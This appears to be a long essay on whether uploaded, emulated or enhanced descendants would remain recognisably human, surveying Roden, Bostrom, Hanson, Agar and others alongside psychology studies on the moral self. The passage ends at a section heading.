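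| Meaning of "human" | What decides it | Is the emulation human? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological species | Belonging to a population that can interbreed | No |
| Bodily form | Looking and moving like a person | Only if she gets an artificial body |
| Make-up of the mind | Thinking, remembering and perceiving as people do | Mostly, at first |
| Values and emotions | Caring about the kinds of things people care about | Yes, at first |
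| Shared life | Being able to understand ordinary people and live among them | Yes, if she slows down |

The biological test is clear but misses much of what people care about. In the bioethicist Nicholas Agar's version, posthumans appear only when enhancement stops some people from interbreeding with the rest. By that standard, someone whose personality had been completely rebuilt would still be human if they could have children with other people. The philosopher David Roden objects in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) that moving genes between species in a laboratory could make barriers to interbreeding unimportant, and that the test can't be applied to beings that don't reproduce sexually.

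Losing her body might also affect the emulation's mind. Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that the human sense of being a self in the present depends on having senses and muscles joined in one organism. If he is right, engineers might have to simulate a body to keep her experience human. Running her faster would matter less. Vinge (1998) wrote that faster uploads would be only weakly superhuman, and that even immortality would leave them within the limits of the "original blueprint".

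Her values are less secure. People's values can shift over a few decades, and she would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. Nobody knows what happens to a human character over that long. Sharing a life with ordinary people would also be difficult, because a question that takes three seconds to ask would last 50 minutes for her. She could slow down to talk, but she would miss six weeks among other emulations for every hour of conversation.

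### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden defines "posthuman" without choosing among these properties. The more familiar approach is to look for a human essence, a set of properties that someone must have to be human. If one of them were the ability to tell right from wrong, anyone who lost it through technology would become posthuman. Defining "posthuman" this way would make posthuman futures easier to evaluate, because each would involve a definite loss and people could ask how much it mattered.

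Roden rejects essences because they seem to play no part in the best scientific explanations. For example, new species can arise when populations stop interbreeding and their differences build up, and explaining this doesn't require an ideal form that all members share. He similarly thinks of humanity as one large historical thing with parts.

Roden also differs from Bostrom in not defining posthumans by their greater abilities. He imagines descendants who share thoughts in some rich form that doesn't use language. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, and gain an ability for which people today have no concept. It would be hard to call this simply an enhancement, but these descendants could still be very different from us.

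His alternative has three parts:

- **Wide humanity** is the whole system of people together with their languages, laws, cities and machines. Anything belongs to it that depends on the system to keep working and contributes to it. Domestic animals, mobile phones and even toothbrushes are therefore "wide humans".
- **Wide descent** covers anything that a technical process produces from some part of this system, and whatever those products go on to produce. Genetically altered children, uploads and AIs can all be wide descendants.
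- **Disconnection** happens when technical alteration allows a wide descendant to leave the system, so that it can function and reproduce independently. It is then posthuman, and so are its own wide descendants.

Roden counts technology as part of humanity because it helped to make people what they are. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk. People can calculate with very large numbers only because they learn written numerals and methods such as long division.

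The emulation is still human in the wide sense as long as people build and power her computer and she does something useful for them. If she and others like her ran their own power stations and chip factories and no longer needed anyone else, they could become posthuman without any change to their minds.

Roden expects his definition to seem strange. Under it, a machine with a completely alien mind would count as part of wide humanity if it needed human electricians, while an independent city of emulations with ordinary human feelings might not. Roden can reply that he is defining separation, not resemblance, and that disconnection implies nothing about what the departing beings are like. But then we can't use his thesis to judge whether they would be recognisably human.

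It is also unclear when a group has left the human system. The city of emulations would take human languages, laws and machines with it. So would a colony of ordinary people on Mars that no longer needed Earth, but most people would say the colonists had extended the human system. Roden can exclude the colonists because technology hasn't altered them. But if they had altered their genes to cope with low gravity, he would have to say how much alteration is enough, which brings back the question of which human properties matter.

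Roden thinks nobody can predict what posthumans would be like, because many different technologies could cause a disconnection. He concludes that people have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman, since they could then judge posthuman life from experience. He replies to those who urge caution that a rule forbidding every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including one to give up a technology. This is a good reply to the strictest form of caution. But he accepts that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, and wanting to understand posthuman life is a weak reason to risk an irreversible disaster.

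### Understanding posthumans and predicting them

Roden's *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract for the same project, uses "disconnection" differently, to mean the possibility that humans could not understand or evaluate posthuman lives. The abstract considers an objection based on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that the idea of a radically alien way of thinking makes sense. Roden replies that this shows at most that someone could interpret posthumans, not that humans could. In the 2013 paper, he suggests that intermediaries who could think in both the human and the posthuman way might help.

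People can also predict a mind without understanding it. Many people on the mailing list where Vinge's essay was debated found it attractive to compare humans facing posthumans with insects facing humans, which suggests that trying to understand posthumans would be hopeless. Finney (1998) accepted the comparison but drew a more hopeful conclusion from it:

1. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people says little about whether human understanding would fail.
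2. They do have simple models of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals.
3. These models work fairly well on people, at the level of detail they capture. A butterfly that treats a person as a possible threat is sometimes right, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans.
4. So even if posthumans' thoughts were far beyond us, we might still predict the parts of their behaviour that we can describe in our own terms.

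Finney thought that arguments from natural selection, such as Hanson's, might provide predictions of this kind.

His argument shows that some prediction is possible despite a huge gap in intelligence, but it gives less reason to think people could predict what they most needed to know. A butterfly's instincts can help it escape a hand, but they don't warn it that a farmer will plough up its meadow. Insects have also had a very long time to adapt to large animals, and many species have died out. After a fast takeoff, people would have to predict correctly without that long trial and error.

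Hanson doubted Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have general theories of minds and computation that could apply to much more capable minds. This is a good reason to expect some understanding, although a person might grasp the principles of a posthuman mind and still be unable to follow its reasoning in time to respond.

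Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist writer, distinguished two claims that people often confuse when they call the future unknowable. In a "Transcension", people change through augmentation or uploading into something completely different that humans can't know. A "Prediction Horizon" is only a date beyond which people today can't foresee or understand much of what happens. Sandberg thought the idea of a Transcension was more dangerous because it tends to end discussion and make people feel helpless.

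Being unable to predict how people will live is therefore poor evidence that they will become unrecognisable. Nobody in 1700 could have described an ordinary working day in 2026, but someone from 1700 who met an office worker would recognise her ambition, boredom and affection for her children. The emulation could likewise have a human mind and be just as hard to predict, simply because so much would happen to her in a week.

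### When people say someone is no longer the same

Psychologists have tested which changes most affect whether people see someone as the same person. The results give some idea of what people look for when they try to recognise somebody, although whether someone is still human is a different question.

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Different groups read that he was mentally unchanged or that he had lost his memories, his desires, his moral conscience or the ability to recognise objects. They then rated how strongly they disagreed that he was "still Jim", from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires,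 and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

Two of the other studies used a scale from 0 to 100%. In one, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each change had altered the friend's true self.

| Kind of trait | Change caused by the pill | Change in the old friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
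| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic thinking skills | not tested | 38% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

The averages combine very different scores for different memories. Losing memories of commuting scored 22%, while losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53%. Becoming unable to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with only 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people care most about traits that affect relationships. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they thought moral traits were the most likely to move with it and physical traits the least likely.

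These results suggest that many people would find the emulation familiar at first, because she keeps the traits that matter most to them and mainly loses physical ones. They would notice more if her values changed during her extra years. But participants mostly judged one change at a time, and the studies did not test a mind without a body or one running a thousand times faster.

The main finding has held up fairly well. Feldman and Wong successfully replicated it in 2025, according to *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies. Heiphetz (2018) found a related pattern in children aged 8 to 10, who thought people would change more if they altered widely shared moral beliefs, such as that hitting is wrong, than if they altered controversial ones.

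It is less clear what the finding means. Starmans and Bloom, in *Nothing Personal* (2018), argue that many of these experiments confuse similarity with identity. Someone back from a life-changing trip may not be "the same person" in the sense of being similar to who she was, but she is still the same individual. Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, gives a similar example about Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. Gage would still have been entitled to the money in his bank account. In a reply to Starmans and Bloom, De Freitas (2018) argues that people see moral goodness as the quality that defines a person, so they think the person no longer exists once it is gone.

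Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested this by repeating the story about Jim and asking how many people it described, not counting the doctors. The ratings for "still Jim" followed the earlier pattern, although the gap between losing memories and losing conscience was smaller and not statistically significant. But 93% of those who read that he had no conscience counted only one person, compared with 86% when his mind was unchanged. This is strong evidence that most participants meant that Jim had become very different, not that someone else had replaced him.

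Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, looked for practical consequences instead. Their participants imagined that a scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that doctors could save only one of the two patients. In the first study, 23% of the 290 participants chose to save neither if both patients had lost their conscience, compared with 5% if both had lost their memories. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were judging identity as well as similarity. However, participants may have felt less duty towards patients without a conscience because they thought them dangerous. In a second study, 288 people chose whom to care for, and losing conscience no longer affected identity ratings more than losing memories did.

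The direction of a moral change matters too. Schwenkler and colleagues also asked people about a fictional version of Gage, and participants agreed more that the original man was gone when he turned from kind to cruel than when he turned from cruel to kind, with average ratings of 3.3 and 2.7 on a seven-point scale. A 2025 replication by Lee and Feldman, listed in FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, supported the related finding that people see changes for the better as closer to someone's true self, though the effect was about half as large as in the original study. People who disagree about what counts as moral improvement could therefore disagree about how much the same altered descendants had changed.

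## The case that humans would change beyond recognition

People could change beyond recognition because they wanted to, or because those who changed outcompeted those who didn't. Either could happen without the other. If a world government ended all competition, people could still gradually improve themselves into something very different. And even if nearly everyone wanted to stay human, a few minds that gave up human traits to work or copy themselves faster might eventually outnumber the rest.

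### Small improvements that add up

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He defines a posthuman by three general capacities:

- **Healthspan** is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive.
- **Cognition** includes memory, reasoning and attention, and special abilities such as appreciating music or humour.
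- **Emotion** is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone whose healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity is far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. A woman who stayed vigorous until she was 200 would be posthuman even if her mind and personality were quite ordinary. Someone can therefore be posthuman in this sense and still be easy to recognise as human.

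His argument starts from what people already value:

1. People spend heavily on medicine and education, and many work for years to become calmer or kinder. They already want more of all three capacities.
2. Those who have the most of a capacity usually still want more of it. Healthy 90-year-olds mostly want another year, and gifted musicians tend to practise more than people with no ear for music.
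3. It would be a strange coincidence if further gains stopped being worth having exactly at the top of the present human range.
4. So posthuman levels of these capacities are probably worth having too.

The evidence for the second step is strongest for healthspan. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41% would not give up any time in their current health for a shorter life in excellent health. Another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. For cognition, he relies on anecdote and personal observation, and he concedes that musicians may practise more because they liked music more to begin with.

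Bostrom also describes how the change might feel. At first your knee stops hurting, you remember names, and you swap four hours of television a day for a jazz band and a novel. You make new friends, because your old ones only want to talk about football. All of this is within the human range. Much later, at your 170th birthday, you speak a language that grew out of English, in which you and your friends share thoughts that no unaugmented human could have.

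People could become unrecognisable through many small improvements without ever choosing that result. Suppose each improvement alters a random 2% of a person's character. After 100 improvements, only about 13% of the original would remain. The person could welcome every step, but they would judge the later steps by values that the earlier ones had changed. At the start, they might not have wanted the final result.

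This need not happen, because improvements can also add abilities without replacing what is already there. Bostrom thinks a person could keep their memories, goals and much of their personality. The 170-year-old he imagines still feels for people who suffer misfortune and works hard to help them. Strohminger and Nichols's participants put so much weight on moral traits that many people might recognise her character even if they could not follow her conversation.

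Bostrom gives the size of the space outside the human range as another reason to expect great value there. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and infers that so much land must contain great riches. This is a fair reason to explore, but Bostrom accepts that a large unexplored space could also contain many terrible ways to live. The argument doesn't show that people could tell the good ways from the terrible ones before they changed themselves.

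### From a good choice to a likely one

Bostrom argued about what would be good, setting aside feasibility, cost, risk and effects on society. Turning his argument into a prediction would require several empirical claims: that the technology will work, that people will be able to afford it and be free to use it, that many will use it, and that their choices will add up to a large change beyond better health.

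The evidence on what people would choose is mixed. In a survey Bostrom cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that living to 100 or more would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol and smoking. He suspects that people answer the abstract question with attitudes their culture approves of, and that most would take a pill for a longer healthy life if offered one. That is plausible, but a pill that altered someone's emotions or closest relationships might be much less popular.

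In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) sees a tendency in "at least some individuals" to look for a way around every human limit. Three years later, he doubted that this was human nature in general, since people have often resisted inventions and persecuted inventors. If both observations are right, free choice would more likely divide humanity than transform all of it, with some people changing a great deal and others staying roughly as they were.

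Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that people who could edit their own beliefs and preferences might use that power to make them permanent. A religious believer could make their faith unshakeable, or someone could adopt a preference that includes wanting to keep it. People who cared about staying human could protect their current values in the same way.

### Moravec's machines and Yudkowsky's archive

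Moravec expected changes far greater than better health and memory. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world run by machines that would be humanity's descendants in culture but not in genes. He thought people could join them by moving their minds into computers.

Moravec did not expect uploaded people to stay human for long. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), an uploaded person at first keeps a simulated body in simulated surroundings. The simulation takes computing power and forces the person to handle all information as if it were something to see or touch, so artificial minds without it would be far quicker. Moravec thought uploaded people would replace one human part after another to keep up, until they were no longer human and had in effect become AIs.

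Giving up a simulated body would be partly a choice and partly a response to competition, since an uploaded person with no rivals could keep one for as long as they liked. It would also depend on how much computing power the body used, which is an empirical question. Using half of the person's computing power on a body would be a serious handicap, but if it took only 1%, most people might think it well worth having.

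In 1998, Yudkowsky described a future in which people change completely and yet ordinary humans remain. He called it "The Archive" and gave it a low probability. In it, people upgrade themselves until they become so intelligent that nothing is left of the old personality. But if computing power and memory are unlimited, earlier versions can keep running. One copy might stay at today's level, others at higher levels, and one at the highest level a mind can reach without dissolving the personality. Millions of versions could alter themselves in strange ways, and the one who first saw the new era would always remain as a backup.

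The most advanced minds in this future would be nothing like people, but the archive would still hold minds that are exactly like them. The archive works only if computing power is so plentiful that nobody minds using it to keep old selves. If it is scarce, each archived person takes up capacity that a more productive mind could use.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to think that the old personality would disappear. He believed that evolution had given people an inconsistent set of goals with no deeper justification, and that each increase in intelligence would give people another chance to reason their way out of them. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect to enjoy chocolate after becoming superintelligent. But a goal can survive without a justification. A person who knows that they like chocolate only because of evolution can still decide to keep liking it. Yudkowsky later gave up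 the idea that greater intelligence would lead a mind to the right goals.

### Change by competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how people could lose what they value even if nobody wanted to. Human traits have so far survived together because nobody can remove a worker's need for sleep or love of jokes. People also take decades to raise a child. A computer could copy an emulated mind quickly, and engineers might learn to edit its parts separately.

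One of his two scenarios begins with uploaded minds that outsource parts of their thinking. A mind can save effort by using a specialist module that does arithmetic or planning better than its own. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so spread more widely. Eventually a network of modules might do all the work, and nothing resembling a whole human mind would remain. If consciousness depends on a kind of organisation that the network lacks, the economy could be rich and inventive but have nobody conscious to enjoy it.

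In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humour, art, sport, friendship and play helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he saw no guarantee that they would always do so. Some may have evolved partly as displays of health or intelligence. Minds that could inspect each other's abilities directly would have less need to show off by telling jokes or dancing.

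*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes one way in which emulations without an ordinary fear of death could have an advantage over those with it. An employer saves an emulation in its most productive state, rested and interested in the work, then runs a fresh copy for each short task and deletes it afterwards. If an ordinary emulation works eight hours in every 24 of its own time and spends the rest on sleep and leisure, fresh copies that only work would get three times as much done with the same computing power. The employer can do this only with emulations that do not object to being deleted.

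### What a 1% advantage does

Much smaller advantages would be enough. Suppose minds that play and minds that don't are equally common at first, but those that don't play make 1% more copies in each generation. After *n* generations, they outnumber the minds that play by 1.01ⁿ to one.

| Advantage per generation | Ratio after 100 generations | After 500 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
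| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | about 21,000 |
| 2% | 7.2 | about 20,000 | about 400 million |

If there is only enough hardware for a million minds, the number that play falls from 500,000 to about 48 after 1,000 generations. After about 1,400 generations, we would expect fewer than one to remain. This would happen even if no mind attacked another or disliked play.

A thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, but minds that copied themselves once a day would go through a thousand generations in less than three years. The speed of copying therefore matters as much as the size of the advantage.

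The calculation depends on five empirical premises:

1. Minds can copy and edit themselves, and copies inherit the changes.
2. The human trait costs more than it contributes.
3. The advantage of dropping it lasts as the other type becomes more common.
4. Resources are scarce enough that one type's growth leaves less for the other.
5. Nobody steps in to stop the process.

The second premise is very uncertain. This kind of selection would not remove a trait whose benefits outweigh the resources it uses, and play might be such a trait if it helps a mind discover things. Nobody knows whether a mind can be intelligent without consciousness, let alone whether losing consciousness would save any resources.

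The third premise often fails in nature. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk given in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge observes that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. In the example above, if the advantage of the minds that don't play shrinks steadily as they spread and vanishes when they make up 80% of the population, the minds that play survive indefinitely as the other 20%.

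### Taking the pressure off

Bostrom's remedy was global coordination. He thought the world might need a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level. This could take many forms, including a democratic world government. It would change which kinds of mind prosper, for example by taxing those that had dropped valuable traits and supporting those that had kept them. In the two-type example, a tax that took 1% of the faster type's growth each generation would cancel its advantage.

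So the intervention could be mild, but it would have to apply everywhere, because the faster type could grow in any region that refused to collect the levy and then spread. Yudkowsky considered a related arrangement in 1998, in which all humanity would upgrade at the same pace. He rated it "very slightly plausible", because he expected cheaters to break it.

Strong property rights might partly protect the minds that play, even without a world authority. If those minds own half the hardware and nobody can take it from them, 500,000 of them can keep running however quickly the others copy themselves. Their share of the world would still shrink if the other type built more hardware and reinvested more of its earnings, but a small share of a vast economy could be enough for a very good life.

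However, property rights protect their holders only as well as they are enforced. After 1,000 generations of faster growth, the minds that don't play might own 21,000 times as much as those that do, and they would have to keep respecting the playing minds' property rights even though they could easily override them. The minds that play would also have to refuse every offer to sell their property or edit themselves.

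Forethought describes how AI might make such a settlement last. Countries could write a treaty and train a general AI to uphold it. They would build military and police systems that also obeyed the treaty, store copies of the AI in many places, and regularly check its successors against the original. Each side would need to verify the real goals of the other's systems, which would require a far better understanding of AI than anyone has now. If defence were also much easier than attack, several powers could keep their own ways of life indefinitely without a single ruler.

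A lasting settlement would remove the pressure of competition, but it would preserve whatever its makers wrote into it, which might not include anything human. If a ruler designed a population to approve of the regime, the same methods could keep that population in place for as long as the regime lasted.

### Whether good values can compete

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines at almost any job. But he says human values could still direct the machines, much as parents who can't fight well can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard.

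If that works, good values might be no disadvantage in competition. Someone who wants a happy world and a rival who wants only paperclips can use the same methods to gain resources, and differ only in what they do with them at the end. Carlsmith worries that some values give their holders an advantage that others can't copy. His main example is the "locust", a mind that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, whereas anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would not.

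Coordination works poorly against such a mind. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race have a reason to agree to slow down, because both would gain, but a locust likes the race. People with good values may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, stop to reflect, or have to protect fragile human bodies. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, but he acknowledges that the necessary control could itself become tyrannical or stagnant.

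How much damage locusts could do depends partly on whether physics makes a settled galaxy easy to defend. If it does, slower minds can keep what they reach. One commenter on the talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80%, and so expected that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about war in space, and these numbers are little more than guesses.

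Millidge is more hopeful because competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and affection, anger at cheats and a sense of fairness all help groups to cooperate. Other mammals have versions of many of these drives. Competing AIs might develop similar drives if none is much stronger than the rest, if they meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved, and if they gain by trading.

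A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, doubts that the result would look familiar. The commenter argues that evolution could have made other tool-using social animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. The objection seems right about the details, since competition may explain why a society has some form of loyalty, but not why people feel it towards a childhood friend or a football team.

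Millidge also lists reasons AIs might not need values of this kind. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A mind that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it might cooperate nearly all the time without any principle against cheating. And if AIs could read each other's thoughts, they would have little use for the habits of trust and suspicion that people rely on.

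Humans might even stop being separate individuals. Empires have stayed limited in size partly because rulers have to rely on generals and officials with their own aims. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. Millidge compares the possible result to the change from single cells to animals. Many minds could join into "super-minds" whose members specialise as liver cells do. He suggests people might take part by connecting their brains directly to AI systems. That could keep them involved in the world's affairs, but a person who became a specialised part of a larger mind would have changed about as much as Bostrom's uploads do when they hire out their thinking.

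Selection also requires a wide range of minds, which AI development may not produce. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, written in 2026, accepts that ruthless strategies would probably win among equally intelligent minds drawn at random from all possible minds. But because training is expensive and developers build on what already exists, they are likely to try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The first superintelligence would then probably be a recognisable descendant of present models, which learned from human writing. This makes a ruthless mind less likely at the start, but gives less protection later if minds become easy to copy and edit and their descendants diverge over thousands of generations.

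## The case that humans would, or should, stay recognisable

Whether people will stay recognisably human is a separate question from whether they should. A forecaster may expect humanity to stay recognisable without caring whether it does, while a critic of enhancement may badly want it to because they expect it won't.

### People who don't take part

Humans might stay recognisable because most of them never change. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, predicted this in a comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which Hanson compiled in 1998. "Most of humanity won't take part", he wrote, because every runaway process meets some resistance. Equipment and power supplies would fail. Those who moved beyond ordinary humanity would still have to deal with the people they had left behind, because they would need physical protection from those who envied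 them. If a small group did disappear from view, Benford thought, everyone else would barely notice.

Vinge disagreed about the dependence because he thought such beings would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't particularly need the people who stayed behind. The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once a failure had been repaired. But he took from Benford's comment the useful idea that the time one person needs to change may have little to do with the time a whole society needs.

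This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would change at once, but it doesn't mean most minds would stay human. Suppose 1% of eight billion people upload themselves and copying doubles their number every year. They start at 80 million and outnumber everyone else within seven years, even if nobody else joins them.

The idea of a divided humanity is much older than Vinge's essay. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined one part of humanity "developing a fully balanced humanity" while the other went "groping unsteadily beyond it". Vinge mentions a scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth and there is harsh competition everywhere else. Recognisable humans survive in both scenarios, though perhaps only as long as their more powerful neighbours leave them alone.

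### Counting the successors as human

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, and he still calls the result human. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that by the end of this century the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain. He says people will remain human in that our species "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond current limitations".

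If that is what being human means, almost no change could make people's descendants stop being human. They could lose their bodies, their affections and their sense of being separate individuals and still be human, as long as they kept trying to exceed their limits. Bostrom also describes the desire for new capacities as being as old as the species, but a trait that old isn't necessarily what makes us human. Jealousy is probably just as old, and few people would say that losing it would make someone no longer human.

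In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) writes that transhumanists often claim to be continuing the humanism of the Enlightenment, since people have always used tools and changed along with them. He says they also predict a radical break in which machine intelligence makes humans obsolete. These claims are compatible if the first is about history and the second is about what the resulting beings are like, but then an unbroken history doesn't show that we would recognise those beings.

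Independently of his definition, Kurzweil also expects technology to match and then exceed the subtlety of the best human traits, including emotional and moral intelligence. If he is right, merged people could be as funny and kind as anyone alive today. But his evidence is mostly about the growing power of information technology, and a mind can understand kindness very well without being kind.

David Brin, another novelist who commented in 1998, asked whether people could design their artificial successors "to think of themselves as human". He didn't say how they would do it. The self-image may be the easy part, since developers can already train a language model to describe itself in almost any way they like. But a machine could believe it was human without feeling any loyalty to people, so the self-image would matter more if the successors also had the loyalties that family members usually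 feel towards each other.

Vinge suggested that a superhuman mind might still be familiar, "a lot like a human" with extraordinarily good intuition. Most of its extra intelligence would work unconsciously, much as people recognise faces without knowing how, and the part that made decisions might be no deeper than a person. Such a mind could be easy to talk to, but if its unconscious part chose which options reached the conscious part, a conversation would reveal little about what the whole mind would do.

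### Minds copied from people

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed forecast of continuity, which relies on copying human minds instead of designing new ones. It assumes that engineers learn to emulate brains before anyone understands them well. An "em" is an emulation that reproduces the signals in one particular person's brain, so it has that person's mental habits. The Future of Life Institute reports that Hanson expects ems to think and feel just as we would. Hanson uses standard economics and social science to work out how they would live.

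| Part of life | What stays familiar | What becomes strange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Love | Ems still want sex and lasting partners | Partners may run at different speeds |
| Status | Ems show off and form social classes | Faster ems have higher status |
| Work | Ems have careers, bosses and close colleagues | Most ems are temporary copies made for one short task |
| Religion | Traditional religions continue | They need doctrines about the sins and deaths of copies |
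| Death | Ems fear war and the theft of their minds | They see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember |

Hanson thinks ems would differ from us about as much as we differ from farmers and foragers. Biological humans would change little. They could no longer earn wages, but they would get rich quickly from their investments and live comfortably on the margins, rather like retired people today.

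Even if each em is recognisably human, ems as a group would be very unlike humanity. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, roughly one in eight million now alive. He describes them as about as exceptional as Olympic champions and heads of state, and expects them to work perhaps twelve hours a day, as they experience time.

A critic at Econlib (2016) objects that employers would choose robot-like people to copy, so it is silly to discuss ems' love lives or religion. Hanson expects productive ems to be more married, religious, extraverted and agreeable than people are today, because he thinks those traits go with productivity. But that link could easily weaken among ems. If marriage helps workers today because couples share housework, it would be of little use to ems with no housework to do.

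The forecast also requires that ems are hard to edit. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex to reorganise usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. He thinks ems might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. The features that support social life, and those we share with most other mammals, should last longest. His assumption is plausible while nobody understands how brains work. But an economy of fast, brilliant ems would have the ability and the incentive to find out, and the competition argument would apply as soon as they did.

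Hanson estimates, by rough extrapolation from earlier eras, that the age of em would last only a year or two. At the typical speed he assumes, a thousand times that of a human brain, this would feel like one or two thousand years to the ems. For biological humans, the period in which their successors had human minds could be over within a year or two.

A more immediate problem for Hanson's forecast is that AI trained on data has advanced far more quickly than brain emulation since he wrote the book. Judging by the rate of progress at the time, he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived. If general AI comes first, employers may have little reason to pay for ems, and AI researchers could help make any ems that do exist much easier to edit.

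### Agar on what humans have reason to want

None of these predictions shows that anyone should try to keep people as they are, but Agar, the philosopher who defined posthumans by their inability to interbreed with humans, has argued that they should. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he opposes what he calls radical enhancement. A later book of his, quoted by Blackford, distinguishes this from moderate enhancement, which he supports. Moderate enhancement improves important abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, while radical enhancement takes them far beyond that. Giving someone the speed of an elite sprinter would be moderate, and giving them the speed of a cheetah would be radical.

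The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), sets out his reasoning in steps, supplying the first step itself:

1. People should do what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what doesn't.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who don't belong to the human species.
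4. So it may create lives that lack value by human standards.
5. So people should not pursue it.

Agar can accept that posthumans would enjoy their lives, but he argues that this gives humans no reason to become like them. Bronstein (2010), in a review of *Humanity's End*, gives the example of chimpanzees, who groom one another for lice and use sticks to eat ants. Few people would want to give up their own pleasures for these, however much chimpanzees like them.

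Agar illustrates the loss with ten-year-old Johnny, who loves model aeroplanes and has a crush on a girl. Thirty years later, he probably cares about neither. He could build a better model than he did at ten, but he no longer wants to. Agar thinks a large enough increase in intelligence would likewise make adults stop caring about their marriages, friendships and causes. Someone who now worries about pollution might come to worry about the galaxy instead. If intelligence kept rising for ever, nobody would have the lasting commitments that he thinks make adults who they are.

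Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had already offered a good reply. Growing up changes a child's mind enormously, but almost everyone thinks it is good for the child, and adults don't usually wish they had stayed children. If so, further growth could be good for adults too.

Agar can answer that forty-year-old Johnny is judging by the values he holds at forty. The disagreement is about whose values should decide, those of the person making the choice or those of the person who will live with it. Blackford, who is sympathetic to enhancement, accepts that we may have to use our present values. But he points out that these already include some openness to change. People become parents or move to another country knowing that it will change what they care about. Using our present values therefore doesn't commit us to keeping them all, and step 5 doesn't follow unless those values count against the particular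 change being considered.

Blackford admits that experience with parenthood is a limited guide to radical enhancement, and he recommends going step by step. This seems a better conclusion than Agar's for changes that people can reverse, such as a small improvement in memory, but a person who has lost all interest in their family may not want to reverse the change.

Agar also relies on a precautionary principle, which puts the burden on defenders of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid the worst outcomes. *Philosophical Disquisitions* objects that he hasn't specified how bad an outcome must be for the principle to apply, how strong the evidence for it must be, or what people should do about it. Without those details, the principle can also count against a ban, since a ban on life extension would leave people to die who might have lived.

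It is also unclear why the top of the present human range should be the limit. A review of Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, argues that computers have already raised our intellectual powers far above what was possible in the eighteenth century. Agar could reply that a computer is a tool and leaves its user's mind much as it was. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the effect on someone's values and relationships more important than the size of the gain. A very large improvement in eyesight might then do less harm than a small reduction in the capacity for love.

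### Human nature and equal rights

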